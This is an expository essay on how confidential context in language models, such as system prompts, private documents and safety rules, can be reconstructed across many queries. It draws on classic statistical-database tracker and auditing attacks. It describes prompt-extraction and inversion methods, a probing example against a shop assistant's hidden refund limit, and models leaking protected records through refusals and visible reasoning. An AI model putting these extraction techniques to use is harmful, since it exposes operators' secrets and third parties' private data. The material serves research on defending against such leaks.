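# Whether a Language Model Can Keep Confidential Context from Being Reconstructed through Many Queries

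## Hidden context and what it means to reconstruct it

A language model is a program that receives text and computes, piece by piece, what comes next. The text it receives for one reply is its context. Users usually see only part of that context. A company that runs a chatbot places its own instructions before the customer's message, and an assistant that answers questions about a firm's files copies passages from those files into the context. Some of this text is confidential, and developers often add a line telling the model not to reveal it.

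Whether that line works depends on what counts as a leak. Extraction means getting the model to state the hidden text, verbatim or reworded. Reconstruction is broader and means working out the hidden content by combining answers, whether or not any single answer states it. Refusals and small regularities in harmless-looking output also count as answers here. People who managed statistical databases faced the same problem in the 1970s.

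### One stream of text

A model keeps no memory between calls. It generates each reply from a context window of limited length. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) describes this window as holding the current message, the conversation so far and the system prompt. The system prompt contains instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Chat software joins these parts into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special tokens mark where each speaker's part begins and ends; the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, sets out one widely used format. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text.

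By convention, the system prompt holds text that the user neither writes nor sees, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This convention governs what appears on the screen, but ordinary models still represent instructions and other text in the same way internally. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes giving the two separate representations, cites experiments in which no model reliably separated them. Marking the boundary between the system prompt and the user message doesn't keep the prompt secret either. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat all mark this boundary, and Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) extracted hidden prompts from all three in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*.

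Hidden text in a model's context takes part in the calculation of every token the model produces, including the tokens of a refusal. Its effect on any one token may be tiny or zero, but nothing in the design forces it to be zero. The instruction to keep the text secret is itself only more text in the same context. By contrast, only the login program uses a website's password. It compares each attempt with the stored password, returns yes or no, and can lock the account after three wrong tries.

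One of the three main kinds of confidential text is the system prompt. For an imaginary bicycle shop, it might read: "You are the shop's assistant. Offer a refund of up to 40 euros without asking a manager. Do not mention this limit." The shop hides the limit because a customer who knew it would probably ask for the full 40 euros.

Private documents often belong to someone other than the person asking. When a stranger writes to an office assistant that reads its owner's mail, the assistant could have this message in its context: "Lena, the new alarm code is 4831. Keep it to yourself." In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) built similar test cases with synthetic hospital, tax and insurance records. Each model received three people's files, a note identifying which of them had logged in, and a rule against sharing anything about the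 other two.

A safety specification is a set of written rules on what a model should refuse, allow or treat with care. One might read, "Explain which cleaning products are dangerous together. Do not give quantities, except to someone who is evidently a chemistry teacher." The exception is the sensitive part, because an adversary who knows it can pose as a teacher. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Just Ask* that a recovered prompt shows which pretext a jailbreak (a request built to get round a model's refusals) has to supply.

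### What the adversary can do

The adversary in this research usually has the same access as an ordinary customer, sending text and reading the replies. A query is one request and its answer. The number of queries allowed varies considerably between experiments. Zheng and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per model, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito about 100 queries, and Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, up to 2,000. Cost and providers' rate limits make such ceilings realistic for one customer, but someone with several accounts can exceed a per-account limit by spreading queries across them.

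An adaptive adversary chooses each query based on the answers so far. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attacks that adjusted to the replies needed far fewer queries than attacks that only rephrased prepared requests.

The adversary can also rehearse before the attack. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), the adversary first queries the same public model with invented secrets in the context and learns how the output shifts as the secret changes. Only the model's provider could notice this stage, because the owner of the assistant under attack has not yet received any messages. The adversary does have to know which model the assistant uses and, in the paper's experiments with numbers, how many digits the secret has.

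Some services return probabilities as well as text. The model draws each word from a probability distribution, a list of perhaps 100,000 numbers, each of which the hidden text may have shifted. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that these numbers are often enough to recover the text that came before them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) recovered 60% of hidden requests for computer code exactly from the probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, while the best earlier method, which read only text, recovered 17%.

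The other addition is visible reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer and that some services display or log. Models often fail to keep private information out of it. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues told models to replace private values with placeholders, but the models still used at least one real value in 19% to 78% of cases. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, exposed a protected record in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

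Kaneko and Baldwin compared how many queries an attack needs with different kinds of access. An attack took about a thousand queries with answer text alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. These figures are orders of magnitude because they summarise seven models and three attacks, only one of which targeted system prompts. Text-only access is still the most worrying case, because every user has it.

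### Degrees of success

The bicycle shop's prompt can leak in several ways. The model might print it word for word or paraphrase it, for example by saying "staff approval is only needed above 40 euros". An adversary might learn only the figure 40, or only enough to guess, with better than chance accuracy, that the limit is below 50 euros.

A model can resist one of these and fail at another. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, Gemma 4 31B never revealed the protected record when an attacker offered a wrong identity number or diagnosis and asked for a correction. But in 96% of cases, it correctly said whether the other patient was born before the person asking. A filter that searches for birth dates would miss this leak, because an answer of "yes" contains no date.

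Exact match is the measure for copies. In the usual version, the recovered text must equal the original. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito instead require every sentence of the original to appear somewhere in the guess, so an added "Sure, here it is" doesn't count as an error. In both versions, a single wrong capital letter means failure.

ROUGE-L is less strict. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the original to get recall and by the length of the guess to get precision. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today". They share only "is" and "today", so recall is 2/5, precision is 2/4 and the score is about 0.44, even though the sentences mean nearly the same thing.

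A worse fault for confidential text is that a reconstruction can score high on this measure while getting the secret wrong. Suppose the adversary recovers the shop's sentence "Offer a refund of up to 40 euros without asking a manager" with 90 in place of 40. Eleven of twelve words match, for a score of 0.92. That is above both the 0.80 at which Kaneko and Baldwin count a prompt as leaked and the 90% recall that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito require for an approximate match, but the adversary still doesn't have the refund limit, which is the only part worth hiding. The paraphrase about staff approval gives the limit correctly and scores 0.20. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in a test on pairs of short software requirements, where paraphrases averaged 55 out of 100 on ROUGE and pairs with different meanings averaged 50.

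Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meanings of two texts. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The measure tolerates rewording, but its scores cluster near the maximum. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) reports an average similarity of 96.7 out of 100 on each of two versions of Llama 2, although the method recovered 21% of the prompts exactly on one and 41% on the other. Nazir and colleagues omitted the measure from their results because they considered it saturated.

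An adversary's success at recovering a single fact or making a guess should be compared with chance. Being right half the time is no better than chance on a balanced yes-or-no question, but it is a serious leak for a four-digit code. For yes-or-no facts, advantage measures the difference from chance. It is the rate at which the adversary says "yes" when the fact is true, minus the rate when it is false. A model's refusals alone can give an adversary an advantage. Otroshi Shahreza reports that Qwen3 32B, with reasoning switched on, refused to say whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. An adversary who reads each refusal as "yes" therefore has an advantage of 0.50.

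The success rate of a single attack therefore depends on how success is measured. Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 commercial models they attacked, counting an attack as successful if repeated extractions from a model had an embedding similarity of at least 0.7 to one another. At a threshold of 0.85, the rate falls to 46.3%. The attack recovered actual prompt text in only 2% of cases, and 68% of the extractions contained little beyond the model's basic identity and generic guidelines, which an informed outsider might have guessed. Agreement between extractions also does not guarantee accuracy, though the two were closely correlated in the cases where the true prompt was known.

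### Counting in bits

Bits measure uncertainty regardless of wording. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and a secret with K equally likely values holds log₂ K bits. The alarm code in Lena's message has 10,000 possible values and holds about 13.3 bits.

A yes-or-no answer removes at most one bit of uncertainty on average, and it removes a full bit when the question splits the remaining possibilities in half. For a four-digit code, the answer to "Is the code below 5000?" leaves 5,000 candidates. Further halving leaves 2,500, then 1,250, 625, at most 313, and so on, until the fourteenth answer leaves one, even though none of the answers contains the code. Thirteen answers can distinguish only 8,192 codes, so fourteen is the smallest number that always works.

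Guessing at a keypad is much slower. A wrong guess rules out one code in 10,000, and a first attempt yields about 0.0015 bits on average. If the keypad locks after three attempts, the code is quite safe. The restriction to guesses at the whole code protects it as much as the limit on attempts does. A language model lacks that restriction because it accepts any question.

Real answers mostly fall between these cases. If half of the people in the records had a mental-health diagnosis, knowing whether Qwen3 32B refused would yield about 0.19 bits on average. Kaneko and Baldwin call this quantity the bits leaked per query: the average reduction in the adversary's uncertainty that one answer brings. From it they derive a floor on the number of queries. To identify one of K equally likely secrets with error probability at most ε, when no answer leaks more than I bits, an adversary needs at least

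((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. For the alarm code and a 5% chance of error, that is 12 queries at one bit each and roughly 1,160 at a hundredth of a bit. The formula gives a minimum, and a clumsy adversary will need more. Answers can also overlap: asking the same question twice gains nothing if the model always replies in the same words.

Capping the size of an answer does not help much. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the general rule that an answer with *l* possible values carries at most log₂ *l* bits. A yes-or-no answer can therefore carry at most one bit, but a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 1,660 bits, more than a hundred times the number needed for the alarm code. Ordinary replies presumably leak a tiny fraction of that, but a length limit does not control the fraction, which depends on how the model behaves.

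A developer might still keep the leak from each answer very small by training the model, filtering its answers or making the output less precise. It is an open question whether limiting the leak from each answer also limits what many answers reveal together. A hundredth of a bit per answer sounds negligible, but a script can send 1,160 queries in an afternoon.

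## Refusing small queries, and the tracker attack of 1979

Database operators in the 1970s started by limiting individual answers. A statistical database holds records about people but gives most users only counts, totals and averages for groups. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) gives the example of a hospital where doctors can open a patient's record but administrators see only statistical summaries.

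Census offices had published group figures for much longer, and their staff could check a table before releasing it, but they still made mistakes. Adam and Wortmann report in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989) that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association figures on 188 doctors in Illinois, split so finely by specialty and area that readers could identify individual doctors. An online database makes such checks harder because it calculates statistics on demand, for any group that a user describes by joining characteristics with AND, OR and NOT.

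The obvious danger is a query about a group so small that the answer reveals something about one person. Suppose a firm's database holds records on 100 employees, and a colleague knows that Karl is the only man in the accounts department. The colleague asks the database how many men in accounts earn more than 50,000 euros. The answer is 1 if Karl does and 0 if he doesn't.

The usual remedy was to limit the size of the group a query could cover. For a database of n records, the operator chooses a number k, and the system answers a query only if it covers at least k records and at most n − k. Without the upper bound, the colleague could ask for the total salary of the whole firm and the total for everyone except Karl, then subtract to get Karl's salary. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz proved that a user can almost always get round this rule, although they report that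 many users and designers believed it would keep individual records confidential.

### The individual tracker

Jan Schlörer, a researcher at the University of Ulm, had published one way round the limit in 1975. A tracker is a permitted query that lets the asker calculate the answer to a forbidden one. Schlörer's version starts from what the asker already knows about one person and splits that knowledge into two parts, A and B. The query "A and B" describes only that person, so the system refuses it. But the asker can often get answers for A alone and for "A and not B", and then subtract:

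count(A and B) = count(A) − count(A and not B)

Denning and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented table of 12 university employees with k = 2. Dodd is a female professor of computer science. The database counts five women, and four women who are not computer science professors, so Dodd must be the only one. The salaries total $90,000 for the five women and $75,000 for the four, so Dodd earns $15,000, although every answer covered at least four people.

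To use this attack, the asker must already know enough to single somebody out. An asker who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science finds two such women and can't tell which of them earns $15,000. In practice, a modest amount of knowledge is often enough. Schlörer found that 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database were unique on ten or fewer characteristics. Someone who knows ten characteristics of a patient can try every way of splitting them, of which there are at most 1,024. If the resulting groups of records are still too small, the asker can add the same unrelated records to both, and these cancel out in the subtraction.

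### The general tracker

An individual tracker works for one person, and the asker has to build another for the next. The general tracker of Denning and colleagues works for the whole database and requires no knowledge of anyone in it. It is any group T with at least 2k and at most n − 2k members. For a forbidden group C with fewer than k members, the formula is

count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) − n

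Everyone in the database belongs to either T or "not T", so the two counts together include each person at least once. They include the members of C twice, because C appears in both queries. Subtracting n from their sum leaves the size of C.

The condition on T guarantees that the system will answer. "C or T" has at least 2k members, since T alone has that many, and fewer than n − k, since C adds fewer than k people to at most n − 2k. The same holds for "C or not T", because "not T" also has between 2k and n − 2k members. If C is too large for the system to answer, the asker applies the formula to everyone outside C and subtracts the result from n.

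Suppose Karl's firm sets k = 5, so the database refuses any query about fewer than 5 or more than 95 people. The firm employs 40 women and 60 men. A general tracker needs between 10 and 90 members, so the women can serve as T. The asker requests the number of women and the number of men, and adds 40 and 60 to get n = 100. Let C be "men in accounts". The query "women, or men in accounts" returns 41. The query "men, or men in accounts" returns 60, because the men in accounts are already counted among the men. The number of men in accounts is therefore 41 + 60 − 100 = 1, so Karl is the only one.

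The asker then adds a salary condition to C:

| Query | If Karl earns over 50,000 euros | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Women, or men in accounts earning over 50,000 | 41 | 40 |
| Men, or men in accounts earning over 50,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Sum minus 100 | 1 | 0 |

Three such conditions narrow eight salary brackets to one, halving the number each time. The second row is always 60 and needs no new query, so seven permitted answers reveal Karl's bracket. If the database also reports sums, the asker can find Karl's exact salary by using total salaries instead of counts in the same formula.

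For Karl alone, an asker could subtract the 40 women from the 41 people who are either women or Karl. Adam and Wortmann explain trackers this way, using the women in a hospital database to pad a query about one man. The longer formula also works when the asker does not know how C and T overlap. If three people at the firm are over 60 and two of them are women, 41 people are women or over 60, and 62 are men or over 60, so the formula gives 41 + 62 − 100 = 3.

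### Raising the limit, and finding a tracker

An operator might respond by raising k. A general tracker can exist only if k is at most n/4, which is 25 for Karl's firm. At k = 25, the system refuses about half of all group sizes, and a tracker with exactly 50 members would still defeat it. Beyond n/4, Denning and colleagues use a double tracker, a pair of groups with one inside the other. This works for k up to n/3. In the table of 12 employees with k = 4, the mathematicians and the professors form such a pair. Four permitted totals of political donations then give Dodd's donation: 1,150 + 950 − 900 − 1,150 = 50 dollars.

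Schlörer later found trackers that can work even when k is close to n/2, so that the system answers only queries about groups of roughly half the database. Denning's textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982) concludes that controls on group size alone are "doomed to failure".

Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 classes that a query can tell apart. For Karl's firm, eleven different job titles would be enough. This variety also makes a database useful to statisticians, so the most useful databases are the most likely to contain a tracker. Schlörer calculated that if all values within a category are equally common, trackers often make up more than 99% of the possible groups. Real data are seldom that even, but the calculation suggests that an attacker can often find a tracker by guessing.

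A systematic search is fast too. Denning describes an algorithm that she and Schlörer published in 1980. It starts with one group that is too small and another that contains the whole database, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second by binary search until one of them has a suitable size. The number of queries grows with log₂ E, where E is the number of different records that the database's categories could describe. The textbook's sample database of students has five categories and 820,000 possible records, so log₂ E is about 20. On a real medical database, the algorithm often needed one or two queries.

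Denning and colleagues concluded that an operator cannot promise both complete secrecy and exact statistics for arbitrary groups.

### Random sample queries

Denning's *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) observed that every known attack depended on controlling exactly which records went into an answer, and proposed giving up some exactness to prevent this. In this scheme, the system finds the records that match a query, keeps each one with a fixed probability p, and calculates the statistic from those it kept. To estimate a count, it divides the number of records kept by p. The choice of records depends on the wording of the query, so repeating a query word for word always produces the same answer.

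Large samples keep the statistics useful. With p = 15/16, the typical error in a count is below 1% for groups of more than about 670 people. The same error defeats a tracker, which extracts a small number from the difference between large ones. In Karl's case, the count of 41 would typically be off by about 1.7 and the count of 60 by 2. The combined error would typically be about 2.6, but the asker needs to tell 1 from 0.

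Denning tried 50 random tracker attacks with p = 15/16 on simulated databases. On average, the estimated frequencies were off by 222% in a database of 100 records and by 759% in one of 1,000. Larger databases gave more protection because the counts that had to cancel were larger and had larger absolute errors.

A sample that keeps 15 of every 16 records will usually include the only record in a group of one, so the system still needs a minimum group size. *Microdata disclosure limitation in statistical databases* (1991) later analysed both controls with a probabilistic model and found that neither gave adequate security alone, but that combining them significantly reduced the risk.

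The other weakness is averaging. "Men hired in 1978" and "people hired in 1978 who are not women" describe the same group in different words, and the system draws a new sample for each. The errors are independent, so the average of many such answers approaches the true count. To know a count to within one record with 95% confidence, an asker needs about

15 × (1 − p)/p × (size of the group)

differently worded queries. At p = 1/2, that is over 450 for a group of 30 and over 1,500 for a group of 100. At p = 15/16, it is roughly the size of the group itself. About a hundred queries would therefore usually be enough to tell whether Karl earns more than 50,000 euros.

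Denning considered several repairs. The system could translate each query into a standard form before sampling, but no efficient method does this for arbitrary formulas. It could also base the sample on the matching records instead of the query's wording, so that every description of the same group gets the same answer. The asker can avoid this by splitting the group, for example into men in sales and men outside sales, and adding the two estimates. A different split gives a new estimate of the same total. Denning judged the scheme strong enough against someone typing queries by hand, but thought a computer might defeat it by generating queries systematically, and suggested monitoring them. Later work built on these ideas by checking each query against the history of answers and calibrating noise to the number of queries.

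### Permitted answers that combine

Denning and Schlörer call a control memoryless if it keeps no record of past queries. The size limit is memoryless, and every query in the attack on Karl meets it. The count of women plus men in accounts, for example, does cover 41 people. The disclosure happens outside the database, when the asker subtracts one answer from another.

A memoryless rule can still work if the answers it permits cannot be combined into a forbidden one. Partitioning prevents exact disclosure in this way. The operator divides the records into fixed blocks of at least two people, and the system answers only about whole blocks. If a query includes only part of a block, the answer covers the entire block. Adding and subtracting these answers can isolate a block but never a person, whatever the order of the queries.

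Answering only for whole blocks makes counts much less accurate. In Denning's sample database of students, a request for the number of men in the class of 1978 returns 4 instead of 3, because the only woman in that class shares their block. A request for the number of electrical engineers returns 8 instead of 4. An operator has to check what someone could work out by combining all the answers a rule permits. The size limit fails this check because it lets the asker choose overlapping groups.

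The same reasoning applies to a language model with a confidential system prompt. An instruction not to mention the refund limit, or a filter that blocks replies containing the number 40, also takes no account of earlier replies. A customer of the bicycle shop can ask whether the assistant will refund 20 euros for a scratched frame, then try 60, 30 and 45 in later conversations. Each reply is ordinary customer service, but together they show that the limit is at least 30 euros and less than 45.

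Averaging also applies to language models, and may be easier there. Denning's system always gives the same answer to the same wording, but a model that samples its words at random can answer the same query differently each time, so an adversary can collect many answers by repeating it.

The tracker formula is exact because the database counts correctly every time, but no such equation links a model's replies. The shop's assistant might approve 60 euros in one conversation, refuse 30 in the next and invent a policy in a third. Four answers are enough to count any small group in a database with a known general tracker, but no fixed number of replies is guaranteed to reveal the refund limit, and the adversary may remain unsure. The model's inconsistency gives some protection, much as sampling error does, but Denning could choose p and calculate the resulting error. A developer has no comparable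 setting for how often a model contradicts itself, and the errors may depend on the secret.

A database operator also knows which records went into each answer. For example, a count of the women in Karl's firm doesn't depend on Karl's salary. Because a model's hidden text can affect any reply, a developer cannot list which queries depend on the secret. Partitioning therefore has no obvious counterpart for a language model as long as the secret stays in the context.

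Denning's broader definition of disclosure is the closer parallel for free text. It includes answers that only narrow a range, rule out one value or make another more likely. Denning measures disclosure in bits, much as Kaneko and Baldwin later did for language models. By this measure, a database could keep perfect secrecy only by releasing nothing, since even an average over all records carries a little information about each person. Denning therefore also counts how many answers a user needs before the remaining uncertainty is unacceptably small.

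## Checking each question against past answers, 1979 to 2013

The attack on Karl's salary worked because the database kept no record of its earlier answers. The obvious repair, called query auditing, is to log past answers and refuse any query whose answer, combined with them, would expose somebody. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, explain why ordinary access control can't do this. An operating system can decide whether a user may read one file without considering which others the user has read, but a database has to take into account everything it has already released to that user.

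Their example is an invented table of nine donors to political parties. Users can query only the total given by all donors who share a characteristic, such as an industry or a region, and each total covers three donors. The twelve totals together determine all nine donations, and eight of them are enough to work out that the first donor gave $60,000.

### Limiting the overlap between queries

Many attacks, trackers included, subtract the totals of two groups that are almost the same. Dobkin and colleagues therefore studied a rule that limits how much two queries may share. Every query asks for the sum of exactly k records, and no two queries may have more than r records in common. If the asker already knows l of the values, finding another one takes at least

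1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries. To isolate one value, the asker has to make every other unknown value cancel, so each of those must appear in at least two queries. The first query brings in k values. Apart from the target and up to l known values, all of them have to appear again, and each later query can repeat at most r.

The smallest case in the paper has four records, with k = 3 and r = 2. An asker who knows nothing in advance can query all four groups of three:

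- Q₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- Q₂ = x₁ + x₂ + x₄
- Q₃ = x₁ + x₃ + x₄
- Q₄ = x₂ + x₃ + x₄

Then x₄ = (Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄ − 2Q₁) / 3. The lower-bound formula guarantees only that the asker needs at least two queries, but every attack in this example needs at least four.

Even a stricter limit of r = 1 lets an asker work out a single value. The asker arranges six values in two rows of three and queries the total of each row, then the total of each column together with a seventh value. The three column queries add up to the first six values plus three times the seventh. Subtracting the two row totals leaves three times the seventh value, after five queries. For groups of k, the same method takes 2k − 1 queries and k² − k + 1 records. At k = 10 it needs 91 records, and Karl's firm has 100 employees, so an asker could find somebody's salary from 19 totals.

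Larger groups can stop the attack. Dobkin and colleagues also proved that a database with too few records is safe under the overlap rule, however many queries the asker sends. At k = 14 and r = 1, an asker without prior knowledge would need at least 105 records, and the firm has 100. But the firm could then answer at most 54 queries in total, because each group of 14 contains 91 pairs of colleagues, no pair may appear in two groups, and the firm has only 4,950 pairs.

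The rule also stops an operator from releasing statistics for both a group and a part of it, such as all patients and all patients on a certain treatment. Adam and Wortmann consider this one of its main drawbacks, and they judge that at typical settings an attacker could easily make the number of queries needed. Reporting medians instead of totals does not help much either. If the database reports only the median of any nine records, without identifying whose value it is, an attacker can find one person's exact value with 17 queries.

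### Auditing totals with linear algebra

An overlap rule counts shared records but doesn't account for what the answers imply. When the answers are totals, an auditor can work out exactly what they imply, because each answer is a linear equation. The answers expose a person if the equations can be combined to give that person's value.

Suppose the accounts department consists of Karl, Mia, Eva and Ruth, and an asker can pick out different groups among them by age, job title and so on. The database has answered two queries, in thousands of euros:

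| Query | Karl | Mia | Eva | Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 140 |
| First minus second | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 10 |

Karl earns 10,000 more than Ruth, but their salaries could be 60,000 and 50,000 or 75,000 and 65,000. The asker then requests their total, which is 110,000. Adding the 10,000 difference from the last row of the table would give 120,000, twice Karl's salary, so the auditor refuses to answer.

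If the asker instead requests the total for Karl, Mia and Ruth, the auditor can answer 158, because no combination of the three equations reveals any one person's value. The auditor has to refuse the total for the remaining group of three, Karl, Eva and Ruth, because it would complete the four-record attack above.

Chin and Özsoyoğlu automated this check in 1982 in a system called Audit Expert. Adam and Wortmann write that the system keeps a matrix of answered queries in reduced form and refuses a new query if it would produce a row with a single non-zero entry. They considered it suitable only for small databases because the work per query grows with the square of the number of records. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* later argued that Audit Expert can also serve large databases in a static mode, which needs much less time and storage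 than the original dynamic mode.

The matrix records only who belongs to each group, not what they earn, so Audit Expert would make the same decisions whatever the salaries were.

But the auditor prevents only exact disclosure. It would release the total of three people's salaries, because the total alone doesn't determine any one of them. If that total is 91,000 euros and nobody at the firm earns less than 30,000, each of the three must earn between 30,000 and 31,000.

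### Yes-or-no records

Known limits on the values matter most when there are only two possible values. Suppose the database records whether each of the four belongs to a trade union, and it has answered three counts:

- Karl, Mia and Eva: 1
- Mia and Ruth: 1
- Karl and Ruth: 1

The linear test finds nobody exposed, because fractions such as a quarter for Karl and Mia would satisfy all three equations. But each person either is or isn't a union member, so fractions are impossible. The last two counts imply that Karl and Mia have the same status and Ruth has the opposite one. If Karl and Mia were both members, the first count would be at least 2. So neither is a member, and Ruth and Eva are. *Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, uses these equations to show why an audit designed for arbitrary numbers fails on yes-or-no data.

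A correct auditor has to check whether anyone has the same status in every yes-or-no pattern that fits the answers. For 100 people, there are about 10³⁰ patterns before the answers rule any out. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003), in *Auditing Boolean attributes*, proved that this problem is coNP-complete. A method that solved it quickly in every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many scheduling puzzles, that have no known fast general method. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

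Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, give a short proof that auditing counts of yes-or-no values is hard. A count of 1 for a group of three means that exactly one of the three is a "yes", and deciding whether a long list of such statements can all be true is a standard hard problem. They also show that small changes in what users may ask can make the audit easy or hard. When the values come from a fixed finite list, auditing only maxima or only minima is easy, but auditing a mixture of the two is hard.

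An operator therefore can't rely on an auditor to be fast on every database and refuse exactly the dangerous counts. A slow, exact check can still work on a small database, and a fast check is possible if it sometimes refuses safe counts. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a fast check of this kind. If each person has a partner of the opposite status who appears in exactly the same queries, swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal anyone's status. The auditor answers when such partners exist and refuses otherwise.

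Unlike Audit Expert, this test uses the confidential data. For a group of two, it permits the count if exactly one is a member and refuses it if both are or neither is. The asker can infer from a refusal that the two have the same status.

### Refusals that leak

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that this is a general problem for auditors that decide on queries as users ask them. A method that correctly checks a finished list of answers can fail on live queries, because refusals can also give the asker information. The journal version was published in 2013 as *Denials leak information*.

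A database holds three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which may be equal. It has reported that their maximum is 9, and the asker now requests the maximum of x₁ and x₂. If that is also 9, the answer is harmless, because either of the two could be the 9 and x₃ could be anything up to 9. If it is smaller, the answer would show that x₃ is 9, so an auditor that checks the true answer will refuse. Because the auditor refuses only in that case, the asker can infer from the refusal that x₃ is 9, which is the fact the auditor was protecting.

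An asker can also combine a refusal with later answers to work out confidential values. In an example that Shmatikov takes from Nissim, three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a value to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of d₁ and d₂, so the sum must be very close to 0 or 200, with both values below 1 or both above 99. The asker then requests the sum of d₂ and d₃, and the auditor, which has logged only answers and not the refusal, reports 50. The asker now knows all three values to within 1 from a single answered query. Since d₂ can't be above 99 if the second sum is 50, d₁ and d₂ must both lie between 0 and 1, and d₃ between 49 and 50.

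### Deciding without looking at the data

The remedy is to decide whether to refuse a query using only what the asker already knows. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has the past queries and answers and the new query, but not the data, could predict whether it will refuse. A refusal then gives the asker no new information, because they could have predicted it.

For the three numbers, a simulatable auditor considers every set of values whose maximum is 9. In some of these sets, such as 5, 8 and 9, the maximum of the first two numbers would reveal x₃. The auditor therefore refuses that query whatever the real values are, so the asker still doesn't know which number is the 9. The auditor can report the maximum of x₃ and two other numbers, x₄ and x₅, because no possible answer would determine any single value.

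The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the real numbers are 9, 4 and 7, even though answering would do no harm. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the largest, answering the refused query would have been harmless two times out of three.

A simulatable auditor has to refuse many more questions when the data is yes-or-no. A count of the yeses in a group might equal the group's size, which would reveal everyone's value. This is possible for any group, so an auditor that forbids all exact disclosure has to refuse every count, even one over a hundred people when about half of them are yeses.

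Unlike the hardness result, these limits do not depend on computing power. A better algorithm could make it quick to audit union membership exactly, and a patient operator can already do so on a small database. But with the three numbers, any auditor that answers when the maximum is 9 and refuses otherwise reveals x₃ by refusing, so no auditor can answer all the harmless queries, refuse all the harmful ones and keep its refusals uninformative.

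An operator who accepts unnecessary refusals can still run several kinds of audit. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed how to audit maxima in this way, and *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method for mixtures of totals, maxima and minima. Audit Expert already meets the condition when the values are unbounded numbers, because its matrix contains no salaries. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (2006) that such an auditor need not refuse many totals if the database is large.

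Kenthapadi and colleagues also relaxed the definition of a breach. Under their probabilistic version, an answer is acceptable if the chance that a value lies in any given small interval stays close to what it was before the asker sent any queries. The auditor can draw imaginary data sets that fit the past answers, calculate the next answer each would give, and refuse if too many of those answers would shift the odds too far. This covers partial disclosure, which Audit Expert misses, and the decision still doesn't depend on the real data. However, the method requires an assumption about how the values are distributed, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that assumption is.

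### Several askers, and what they already know

All of these methods depend on knowing which answers each user has seen. Suppose the database keeps a separate log for each user. Ana requests the total salary of Karl, Mia and Eva, and later the total for Karl and Ruth. Ben requests the total for Mia, Eva and Ruth. Neither can work out anyone's salary alone, but if they share their answers, they have three equations that give Karl's. Adam and Wortmann make the same objection to overlap limits, which fail as soon as users cooperate.

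The safe solution is to keep one log for all users, as if they were a single person. The auditor then refuses Ana's second query even if she and Ben have never met. The supply of answers is limited, so early queries restrict what other users can find out, and someone could use up the supply on purpose. With a simulatable auditor, the shared log does not create a new leak. Ana may be unable to predict a refusal that depends on Ben's queries, but she can't learn more from it than the two of them would know together.

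An asker's outside knowledge is harder to handle because it never passes through the database. In the four-person department, the total for Karl, Mia and Ruth was safe to release to a stranger, but Mia knows that she earns 48,000 euros. She can take the first total, subtract the second, add the third and subtract her own salary. In thousands of euros, this gives 150 − 140 + 158 − 48 = 120, which is twice Karl's salary.

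An auditor can allow for this by adding each value a user already knows to the matrix as another equation, but only if the operator is aware that the user knows it. The operator can assume that employees know their own salaries, but can't list what they have heard from colleagues or read in a newspaper. Under the formula of Dobkin and colleagues, the minimum falls to one query for someone who knows k − 1 values, because they can request a total for those people and one other person, then subtract the values they know.

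An operator could assume the worst case, in which the asker knows every salary but one. Any exact total that includes the remaining person then reveals that person's salary, so the auditor has to refuse every total. However good its log is, the auditor cannot give exact answers and also protect against arbitrary outside knowledge. Miklau and Suciu's *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange* proposes an information-theoretic test of whether published data disclose anything about a secret that accounts for both collusion and outside knowledge.

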